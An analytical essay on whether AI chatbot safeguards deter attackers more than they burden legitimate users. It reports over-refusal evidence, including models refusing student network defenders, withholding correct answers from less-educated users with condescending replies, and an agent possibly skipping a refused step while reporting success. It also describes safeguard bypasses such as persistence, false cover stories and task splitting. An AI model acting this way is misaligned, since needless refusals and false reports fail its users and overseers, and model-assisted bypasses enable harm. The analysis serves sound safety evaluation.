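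Some details of the plans were wrong. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* that one chatbot drew a map with roads in the wrong places. An attacker who visited the site would notice that mistake, but a beginner might not notice a technical one. Even a viable plan must still be carried out, and in the laboratory trial AI had no clear effect on whether novices completed practical work.

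### How much skill the bypasses took

The false identities controlled what a chatbot could infer about the investigators but didn't make them beginners, because they still had whatever they knew about AI and attacks. They also had time to prepare, since GAO's audit began in December 2025, months before the tests, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). GAO says the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

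The failure of the ready-made prompts may be more informative about beginners. Someone who could only copy a prompt from a published study would presumably have got no further than the investigators did at first. But developers can read the same studies and train their models to refuse those prompts, so a newer bypass from a private group might have worked better.

The investigators got past the safeguards by adapting to each answer and continuing after a refusal. This takes persistence and some sense of how chatbots respond, which many people pick up through ordinary use. The tests therefore weaken the filter claim for anyone willing to spend about a day trying. They don't measure how many malicious users would stop at the first refusal, because the investigators' job was to continue.

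Four tests are also very few. If each test had a 47% chance of success, all four would succeed about 5% of the time. The results make it unlikely that the safeguards would stop most investigators like these, but the safeguards might still stop nearly half. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's work on IT and cybersecurity, told reporters that the tests were not "a statistically significant sample", Lichtenberg reports.

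GAO's investigators started with free accounts and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits. Limits on free use add friction, mainly for people who need many tries, but anyone who can afford a subscription can avoid much of it. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI objected to GAO's use of a paid US account, which the company said has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. Paying customers may well be less dangerous on average, partly because a payment can help the police identify them. But if subscribers get looser safeguards, someone planning a serious attack could cheaply subscribe to get them.

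### Was the information available anyway?

The companies also objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have produced the same material. GAO agrees that the information wasn't new but says the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months".

That comparison is only a judgement because there was no control group. GAO could have given similar investigators the same scenarios and a search engine, then asked the bomb squad commander to assess both sets of plans without knowing which group had written each one.

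If GAO is right about how much time chatbots save, the safeguards removed very little of that saving. Suppose that planning an attack takes 120 hours with a search engine, two hours with an unprotected chatbot and 12 hours with a protected one. These numbers are invented, except that 12 hours is roughly the upper limit in GAO's tests. The protected chatbot still saves 108 of the 118 hours that an unprotected one would save, so the safeguards remove about 8% of the saving. A delay has to be judged against the time the task would take without AI, because an extra ten hours may not deter someone who would otherwise face three weeks of research.

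Without that comparison, it is also hard to place GAO's bypasses on Anthropic's draft severity scale. Public information would score low for gains over existing tools if a search engine were nearly as good, and higher if the chatbot really saved weeks. On ease of use, the common techniques would raise the score, but the hours of improvising would lower it. A company using the scale to decide which bypasses to fix first might therefore rank these anywhere from minor to fairly serious.

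### The companies' replies

According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the tests and judged that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. The investigators still got a plan that GAO considered viable.

This has at least two possible explanations. The three bad responses may have contained most of the dangerous information, in which case OpenAI needs to catch a few more individual answers. Or the plan may have come mainly from the other 322 responses, each acceptable by itself. A filter that judges one answer at a time would then miss the problem however accurate it was, and OpenAI would need to assess whole conversations. We can't tell from the total of three which explanation is right. Either way, the percentage of acceptable answers is a poor measure of whether a persistent user gets what they want.

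OpenAI and Google pointed out that GAO had tested older models, and all four companies said they had improved their safeguards since. Only repeating the tests could show whether the changes would have stopped the investigators. Anthropic told GAO it doesn't dispute that "a determined tester can get harmful content" from its system, Lichtenberg reports. In June, it had said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to bypasses. Anthropic therefore accepts the part of the burden claim that concerns determined users, though it maintains that its classifiers make bypasses difficult.

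Safeguards that act after a conversation did little in these tests. One company locked the investigators' account, but only after the chatbot had provided the information, according to Raw Story. Parts of a conversation about the grid disappeared from another platform, possibly by mistake. A user whose account is suspended still has the plan, but the company might prevent an attack by alerting the police. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO report, wants to require companies to report illegal activity.

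### Chatbots that help without much resistance

A user needs to bypass a safeguard only if the chatbot refuses. In November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots while posing as 13-year-olds interested in violence, and most of the chatbots helped.

This looks worse than GAO's finding that all four chatbots it tested resisted to some extent, but the two tests differ. CNN and the centre ran theirs several months earlier and included at least six chatbots that GAO didn't test. GAO also asked for complete attack plans, and such requests are easier to recognise as dangerous than a single question about a place or a weapon.

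For an unskilled malicious user, the least protected popular chatbot may matter more than the best protected one, because trying ten chatbots takes patience but no skill at bypassing safeguards.

### Bypasses that took much longer

Some safeguards have been much harder to bypass. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early test of classifiers designed to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass, meaning one method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one, and nobody found it.

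That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic built a lighter one, which increased refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points. In February 2025 it invited the public to try to bypass the safeguards on a demonstration and get answers to eight questions. Of 339 participants, four got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal bypass. The participants worked for an estimated 3,700 hours in total, an average of about 11 hours each.

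GAO's investigators spent a similar amount of time on each chatbot and succeeded every time, while about 1% of the participants in Anthropic's demonstration succeeded. The subject probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic built its classifiers for a narrow group of weapons and set a demanding standard for success, whereas GAO asked about ordinary explosives, drones and firearms and needed only one usable plan. We also don't know how skilled the demonstration's participants were, and some may have given up after a few minutes.

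The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal bypass for biological misuse in the first model, and more than seven hours in the second. But the institute found a bypass in every system it tested, and it reported that protection varied widely between companies and between subjects.

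These are hours of expert time. A beginner working alone might need weeks to find the same bypass or might never find it, so a seven-hour barrier for experts could stop nearly all beginners. The barrier stops far fewer of them once an expert shares the method. For a skilled attacker with a long project, seven hours is little time, especially if the bypass is universal and works for every later question.

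### Switching to an open-weight model

A malicious user can also switch from a company's product to an open-weight model. If they run it privately, no outside classifier checks their requests and there is no account to close.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. That makes it roughly as capable as the best closed models of early September, which were newer than those GAO tested in the spring. If the models GAO tested could assemble an attack plan from public information, Kimi K3.1 Pro presumably can too. For tasks like these, stronger refusals in closed models now protect mainly against people who don't switch to an open-weight one.

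The gap matters more for hacking, where newer models can do things that older ones can't. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro a week later, so the gap may have narrowed. The results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's tests suggest that even a few months can make a large difference.

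Switching also takes some effort. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so a private user has to rent servers or settle for a smaller, weaker model. Renting costs money, requires some technical knowledge and may leave a payment record. Using a website that hosts the model is much easier, but the site's owner can add filters and see the requests. Removing a model's refusals takes skill, but once someone has done it and published the altered copy, anyone can download it.

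A programmer may be able to switch to an open-weight model in an afternoon, while an unskilled user may find it easier to keep rephrasing a request to ChatGPT than to set up a server. Open-weight models therefore weaken safeguards most against people with general computing skills, even if they know nothing about bypassing a chatbot.

Developers of open-weight models can leave dangerous material out of the training data, since this safeguard stays in place when someone downloads the model. Moonshot did this with material on cyberattacks for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, so its failure rate doubled.

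However, its predecessor had scored only 33%. The new model would have gained 57.5 points without the removal, which cut that gain by about a sixth. Much of a model's hacking ability may come from its general programming skill, which Moonshot couldn't remove without making the model worse for everyone. A skilled user could also try to restore what is missing by training the model on hacking material. Someone without that skill would have to use the model as it is, but it would still be much better at hacking than its predecessor.

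## Measurements of refusals to legitimate users

In the worked example, the safeguard wrongly refused 2% of legitimate users. Real rates vary widely. Anthropic's lighter weapons classifier barely increased refusals in ordinary use, but some kinds of legitimate security and science questions are refused more than a third of the time. The wording of a request and what users disclose about themselves also affect the chance of refusal, so skill with chatbots helps legitimate users as well as attackers.

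### Students defending a network

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students defend working computer systems against professional hackers. Because the contest is authorised and the students are defending, every refusal counts as a mistake. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

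The models most often refused requests for help with system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them (43.8%), and malware analysis (34.3%). They refused no requests about reading system logs. Knowing the type of task hardly helped to predict which requests the models would refuse, so the tasks with the highest refusal rates probably made up a small part of the data.

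Requests with terms such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for those without. Campbell and colleagues describe the two sets as equivalent in meaning, but the percentages fit the overall refusal rate of 12.2% only if the second set is all the other requests, including those about quite different tasks. In that case, only about one request in 20 used such terms, and nearly nine in ten refusals went to requests that didn't. Avoiding a few suspicious words would therefore have prevented only a small share of the refusals.

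Models refused students more often when they said they had permission. Requests with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team", meaning the defending side, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. People may be more likely to explain themselves when a request sounds dangerous, so the researchers also removed the explanations and tested the same tasks again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which closes about four fifths of the gap. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them falsely.

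The true effect of rephrasing may be smaller. Campbell and colleagues write that they rephrased "refused prompts", and if they resubmitted only those, some might have succeeded on a second try without any change. Half of the requests that combined attack-related terms with a claim of permission were refused. This is the paper's most striking figure but also its weakest, because the other percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

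If the effect is real, it puts honest beginners at a disadvantage. They naturally respond to a refusal by explaining who they are and why they need help, which seems to have made these models more likely to refuse. A more experienced chatbot user would leave out the explanation and describe the task in neutral terms, a mild form of bypass skill that works just as well for an attacker.

All three models date from 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed how their products refuse. Each conversation in the data is one request and one answer, so we can't tell whether students got help by asking again. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, and they counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. Some students they counted as refused may have got part of what they needed.

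### Education, language and country

Telling a chatbot about yourself can also backfire when the subject is harmless. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short biography of the supposed user before each question, varying the person's education, level of English and country, and compared the results with those for the same questions without a biography.

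On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers. Accuracy fell most for users in both groups. Results by country were less consistent. Among highly educated users, Claude Opus did significantly worse for Iranians, while the other two models showed essentially no differences between countries.

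Claude Opus declined to choose an answer almost 11% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users no more often than anyone else. Of Claude Opus's refusals to less educated users, 44% used condescending or mocking language. One described a question's terminology as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

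Most of these questions were not dangerous, so preventing misuse can't explain the pattern. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may have discouraged the model from answering users it might mislead, even though it gave other users the correct answer. If so, an attempt to protect these users instead withheld correct information from people who may have had the fewest other ways to get it.

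Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies exaggerated real differences between people. Few users introduce themselves before asking a science question, but chatbots that remember details from earlier conversations may gradually collect the same information. The three models tested are more than two years old, so the size of the gap may be different in current models.

Some disclosures helped, as Claude Opus was more accurate for a highly educated American man than for a user with no biography. As with the security students, users who knew how the model responded to personal details could get better answers than those who told the truth about themselves. They could, for example, claim a doctorate they didn't have.

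### False refusals by Anthropic's Fable models

The blocks that Fable 5's users complained about came mainly from its classifiers. In its own tests, Anthropic found the underlying model very rarely refused harmless requests on subjects such as users' wellbeing. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the requests they caught were harmless.

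Blocks were much more common in some subjects than that average suggests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside testers counted refusals as wrong answers, the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.2% to 55.6%, and its rank fell from 2nd to 94th. The safeguards must have blocked roughly two fifths of the questions. A science student could therefore find the product almost unusable for coursework while most other customers never noticed a problem.

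Blocked users usually still got an answer from a weaker model, which reduces the harm of a false refusal. In another test from the same article, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those diverted to it. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap only roughly measures what users lost.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, allows a cleaner comparison because the company sells the same model with two levels of safeguards. The model scored 55.8% on a test of programming tasks with the full safeguards and 60.9% with the lighter set, which only approved customers get. If none of the difference is due to chance, the full safeguards kept users from completing about one in twelve of the tasks they otherwise could have, even with a weaker model filling in.

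Stopping a session in the middle of a task can disrupt a user's work more than leaving a single question unanswered. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that this happened to some users who made harmless requests.

### Why Anthropic accepted so many mistakes

Anthropic says it blocked nearly all biology questions at first because refining the classifier before launch would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. This is a reasonable defence of the launch, because customers in other fields got the model sooner and biologists could still use the older models.

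The defence is weaker for a change Anthropic made to its cybersecurity classifier soon afterwards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

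Anthropic's tests suggest that this extra blocking prevented little harm. Several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the same exploit. In the formula, u was close to 1 for this task, so a refusal barely hindered an attacker, while ordinary programmers got more false alarms. Anthropic may still have had good reason to make the change, since the new classifier was part of its response to the export controls, which ended when it redeployed the model.

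Two later revisions loosened the restrictions. If Anthropic had been diverting nearly all biology questions, the 85% cut in August left about 15% still going to a weaker model, many of them intentionally. In September, Anthropic instead described the improvement as an 85% fall in blocks on harmless medical and elementary biology questions. The two descriptions would be equivalent only if blocks had fallen at the same rate for harmless and risky questions, which wasn't the aim.

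The September release also made the cybersecurity safeguards intervene about 60% less often per Claude Code session. This was partly because Anthropic began allowing the model to search for software flaws. A company can reduce false refusals by making its classifier more accurate or by allowing more kinds of requests. Both changes help legitimate users, but the second also lets more attackers through.

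### Complaints about Gemini

The evidence about Google's Gemini is much weaker. According to The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), users complained after an update in late August that the app was blocking both fiction that mentioned blood and a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The app's average rating in Google's store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

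These complaints show that some people met refusals they thought absurd, but not how many. Annoyed people are more likely to post, and the rating may have fallen for other reasons. The article also dates one forum post inconsistently, to 9 August in one place and to 9 September, a day after the article appeared, in another. Sending the app a fixed set of harmless requests before and after the update would have shown whether the filters had become stricter.

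### Questions about the safety of drugs

Someone who asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous may be a worried parent, a nurse or a person thinking about suicide. A false refusal could leave the parent guessing at a dose. A count of refusals should therefore give more weight to refusing this kind of question than to refusing to write a short story.

Anthropic meant its August revision to let through everyday health questions and to give healthcare professionals more help with clinical work, but the company still diverts toxicology questions to a weaker model. A question about a dangerous dose could count as either everyday health or toxicology, and Anthropic gave no separate figure for such questions. Diverting a question about a common medicine probably does little harm, because the weaker model is likely to know the answer.

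A complete refusal is more serious. In the 2024 experiment, Claude Opus refused to answer some users on subjects including drugs and female health, particularly users with little education and those from Iran or Russia. Poole-Dayan and colleagues don't report refusal rates by subject, and their questions came from general tests, not from patients. A more useful study would take real questions about doses and drug interactions, write each one in both clinical language and slang, and have pharmacists judge the answers. If slang produced more refusals, people without medical vocabulary would be getting less safety information than professionals.

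### How verified access works

Verified access could solve the security students' problem, because the model would no longer have to judge a claim in the prompt. The table summarises the two main cybersecurity programmes, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help pages. OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak.

| Level | Who can apply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Identity or business check, description of the security work, secure login |
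| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that test security by attacking systems | The above, plus background checks on staff, company-controlled devices and proof of expertise |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | For individuals: paid plan, identity check and a physical security key |
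| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Review of the organisation and its intended use |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. The two-day target is an improvement for defenders, since Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a general target of seven business days in October. But even two days is too long for someone who is first refused during an attack, so the programme works best for people who know in advance that they will need it.

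Approval doesn't remove every obstacle. Anthropic warns approved users that some permitted work may still be refused, and its cybersecurity programme leaves the biology safeguards unchanged. At OpenAI, individuals can get only Daybreak Blue, which leaves the standard safeguards in place on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest model. A freelance researcher who pays for a plan, buys a security key and passes the identity check could therefore still meet the same refusals on that model as users without approval.

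Both companies want to prevent criminals from gaining access through the programmes. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. When reviewing an organisation, it considers whether others could divert the access or compel the organisation to share it. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. OpenAI argues that its checks, combined with its other safeguards, reduce the risk of misuse, but doesn't expect them to prevent all of it.

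### Who gets left out

The engineer techtipsy, whose repair Claude Code blocked, looked into Anthropic's programme but decided not to apply. techtipsy objected to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention with no guarantee of approval. The engineer instead used an open-weight model on a European host, which also confirmed the flaw and checked that the fix had worked.

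Anthropic says that nobody needs verification to patch a known flaw, so applying to the programme would have been a slow way around the classifier's mistake. But the engineer also wanted to test whether published exploits would work against the company's services. Anthropic deliberately restricts that kind of work, and Defense Access is meant for people who do it. Applying is more worthwhile for a full-time security tester, who can use the access for hundreds of tasks, than for a product engineer, who may need it only a few times a year.

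Other people can't qualify. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't overrule a failed identity check or explain the reasons. It also removed some individuals' access because of its own technical error, and asked them to apply again without promising to restore it. Anthropic rejects student cards, photocopies and digital identity documents. A security-testing firm without an established credential, such as an accreditation, must have been registered for at least a year to get Red Team Access.

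Biologists have fewer options. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers, but its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Anthropic has a similar programme, which it had recently expanded when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026.

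Verified access therefore mostly helps skilled legitimate users who have an employer, the right documents and regular work in the field. It reduces the advantage of knowing how to phrase a request but gives an advantage to people who can produce credentials. It does not help someone who asks about a medicine or a strange symptom and has no profession to verify. Unskilled legitimate users can benefit only from more accurate safeguards.

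### What refused users do next

All these studies count refusals, but the harm depends on what people do afterwards. They may rephrase the request, switch to another tool or give up. The only evidence on this is scattered anecdotes. The engineer switched tools. In the OpenAI forum discussion *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, one person who failed verification got a refund and moved to another product. Another became afraid to ask ChatGPT anything about security in case the company closed their account. That person may get fewer refusals in future because they ask fewer questions, and this would look like an improvement in the statistics.

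In an invented example, 60 of every 100 people who meet a false refusal rephrase the request in a minute, 30 spend ten minutes switching tools, and ten give up on something that would have saved them two hours. Together they lose 26 hours, 20 of them from the ten who give up. The average loss is about 16 minutes, or $3.77 at Herley's value for people's time. At that average, the safeguard in the worked example would have to prevent incidents that each do about $62,000 of harm to be worthwhile, compared with $20,000 when each refusal wasted five minutes.

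People who know how to rephrase a request, or which other model to try, are presumably less likely to give up. Unskilled users could therefore lose much more than skilled users even if both groups face the same rate of false refusals. Refusal rates can't test this part of the burden claim. An AI agent that meets a refusal may also skip the step without telling anyone. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent defending a network could leave it exposed while reporting that the job was done.

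AI companies could measure much of this from their own records. They could check how often people rephrase a request after a refusal, how often the new version succeeds and how many people end the session. To measure the effect of the refusals themselves, a company could refuse low-risk requests slightly less readily for a randomly chosen group of users, then compare what that group and other users accomplish. Companies would need surveys to learn whether people who left went to a competitor or abandoned the task.

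The same information would help test the filter claim, because the number of malicious users a refusal stops also depends on whether they rephrase, switch or give up. A company that studied only its honest users would learn little about this, since someone planning a crime may be more persistent than someone doing homework.

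## Case records of criminal misuse and of users in crisis

AI companies publish reports on some of the malicious users they have banned. Lawsuits describe in similar detail people who harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, although the plaintiffs' claims are allegations. These records cover real crimes and crises that nobody could stage in an experiment. But they are a poor guide to how often safeguards work, because someone who gives up after one refusal seldom appears in them.

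### Six cases from company threat reports

The cases in the table come from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). The skill levels are rough judgements based on the companies' descriptions.

| Who | Apparent skill | Did safeguards intervene? | Did they get further? | What ended it |
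|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller in the UK | Low | No refusals reported | Yes, sold working ransomware | Anthropic banned the account |
| Iranian malware developer | Unclear | Claude refused most openly malicious requests | Yes, by dividing up the work | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| China-linked hacker | Had already broken into a system | Gemini refused at first | Yes, by giving an innocent purpose | Google disabled the hacker's accounts and other assets |
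| Russian espionage group | High | No refusals reported | Yes, targeted over 20 organisations | Anthropic says it disrupted the operation |
| Platform selling scientists covert access to Claude | High | A classifier blocked a request | Yes, with other companies' models | Bans, but the operator came back |
| North Korean malware group | High | Anthropic banned two accounts before any prompt | Not with Claude | The group abandoned its other accounts |

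The British ransomware seller is the clearest example of an unskilled offender succeeding with AI. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller had advertised it on criminal forums since at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic judged that the seller couldn't have written the encryption or fixed problems without Claude. Anthropic doesn't say how many people bought or used the software.

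Anthropic reports no refusals, so the case mostly shows what a beginner could do when safeguards didn't intervene. AI seems to have greatly improved this person's chance of success, so an effective refusal would have prevented a lot of harm. It would also have kept the software from the seller's customers, who needed even less skill.

Refusals did not stop the Iranian developer. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller tasks. The developer got help with fake login pages and with software for spying on people's computers. As in GAO's covert tests, refusing most single requests did not stop a persistent user.

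Gemini at first declined to help the China-linked hacker find weaknesses in a system the hacker had already compromised. It helped once the hacker claimed to be in a cybersecurity competition, and the hacker kept using that excuse. An Iranian state-sponsored group responded to refusals by posing as students. The students who really were defending a network in a competition seem to have met more refusals when they explained themselves. These cases involved different models, and Google's report is more likely to include excuses that worked than excuses that failed. Still, a stated purpose seems to be a poor way to distinguish attackers from defenders.

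Anyone can invent an excuse, but dividing a program into harmless-looking parts and fitting them together takes some knowledge of programming. Skill in a domain can therefore also help a user bypass safeguards. A beginner who needs the model to plan the whole project will find it harder to hide what the project is.

The Russian group already knew how to hack. Its targets were mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and included government ministries, embassies and makers of drone parts. The group used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Skilled hackers have long done this by hand, so the group mainly gained speed. That left defenders with less time between learning to recognise a piece of malware and facing a new version.

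### What bans and blocks achieved

Companies often ban an account after it has produced something harmful. In 2025, Anthropic found a Russian-speaking developer whose malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public site for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. In another case, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished system runs on the agency's own computers with a different AI model, so the ban doesn't affect it.

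The platform in the table sold Claude to scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved. The operator was back within days, and then changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had described as a way of dealing with over-refusal.

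This is a well-documented example of substitution by skilled users. One operator handled the bypass for dozens of researchers, who needed no bypass skill themselves.

Another researcher, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, kept using Claude. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher spent several weeks using two of its weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. If so, the safeguards reduced the help an expert received but didn't stop the research. Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, and the researcher may also have used other companies' models without Anthropic knowing.

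The North Korean group is the only one of the six that got nothing from the model. Its members created four accounts in October 2024, and Anthropic's automated checks immediately banned two of them for using internet addresses already linked to the group. The members abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. Their campaign, which infects software developers' computers through fake job offers, later compromised more than 140 victims, according to outside researchers. The group might have compromised more with Claude's help, but nobody can tell from this record.

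### Who is missing from the reports

Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. Even a complete list of banned accounts would underrepresent people who gave up early, because they do little worth investigating.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help with a crime. A refusal makes 900 of them give up, and the company later catches 50 of the 100 who got through. If its report describes only those 50, the safeguard will have failed in every case it describes, although it stopped 90% of the people who tried. If the 900 had instead switched to an open-weight model on a private server, the company would publish the same report. The two possibilities have opposite implications for the filter claim, and readers can't tell from threat reports which one happened.

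Many offenders appear to use several tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the company was increasingly finding people who appeared to use more than one AI model. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that they may use different models at different stages. Google found that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, had used malware against Ukraine that queried an open-weight model for commands to collect documents from the victim's computer. The group reached the model through a public hosting service. Running it privately would have left even less evidence.

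Selection also makes a low count of misuse cases hard to interpret. In its 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Strong safeguards could explain this, as Anthropic suggests for hacking. But Fable 5 was available for at most three of those nine months, and malicious users may have preferred models with weaker safeguards or escaped detection.

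The same problem affects the reports' claims about skill. Anthropic writes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of its examples is a lone French-speaking activist who attacked political parties, media outlets and think tanks in Europe. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and stole political parties' donor and member records. But the activist also built a custom scanning tool and, with Claude's help, a way to exploit a previously undocumented flaw. Without knowing what the activist could do before using AI, we can't tell how much of this was uplift.

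In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that "orchestration" now distinguishes high-risk offenders from low-risk ones, rather than technical skill. Orchestration presumably means organising AI agents to carry out many steps of an attack. That is also a skill, though it's closer to skill with models than skill at hacking. If Anthropic is right, a person's ability to write code has become a worse guide to how dangerous they are. But the analysis covers only people Anthropic caught, and the most skilled hackers may be the best at avoiding detection.

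### The Binance theft

The activist worked for a month with access keys stolen from Anthropic's paying customers, so the requests seemed to come from legitimate users. The thieves who took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used the exchange's own AI tool. The FBI blames North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). North Korea denies responsibility.

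*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's account of the attack. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned about his work and his colleagues. In September, they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several rounds of interviews with an invented company, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

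On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script, and within four minutes emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency. They then moved on to others. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted.

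Refusals by public chatbots would not have affected the step that used the internal tool, because the attackers didn't need an account with an AI company. Identity checks might not have helped either, because they depend on the verified person being the one typing. The attackers were working from a real employee's computer, after spending months getting into a position to act as that employee.

The theft is weak evidence about uplift, because the attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached the other two developers without AI. They were also skilled at deceiving people, which took up most of the five months. The case is more useful as a lesson about what a company allows its AI tools to do. A tool that can't change another employee's system can't do so for a skilled attacker either. Similarly, friction such as a compulsory delay on very large transfers, with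 approval from a second person on a separate device, would hinder an expert as much as a beginner unless the expert could also get control of the approval system.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Unlike these offenders, users in crisis are usually not trying to defeat a safeguard, and those who get past one may not need technical skill.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to their complaint, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and over several months began confiding in it about his suicidal thoughts. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information it should have withheld. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

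OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing safety measures.

The two accounts disagree about who was to blame, but both describe a bypass and safeguards that responded many times without ending the danger. According to the complaint, the teenager gave a harmless reason for some of his questions after ChatGPT indicated that one would make a difference. If that is true, the bypass took no more skill than answering a question. OpenAI's argument about its terms of use may matter in court, but it is hard to see how a rule against bypasses could protect someone in his state of mind.

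### Safeguards that weaken over time

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. It gave the example of a model that suggests a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. A user can get such an answer just by continuing the conversation, without trying to bypass the safeguards.

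This makes persistence more dangerous than the earlier calculation about repeated tries suggests, because that calculation assumed a constant chance of success. If each message has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 messages is about 39%. If the chance per message instead rises steadily from 1% to 5%, the total is about 78%. These numbers are invented, and real messages aren't independent. The safeguard may be weakest for the users who most need it, because the people who talk to a chatbot for longest may include many of the loneliest and most distressed.

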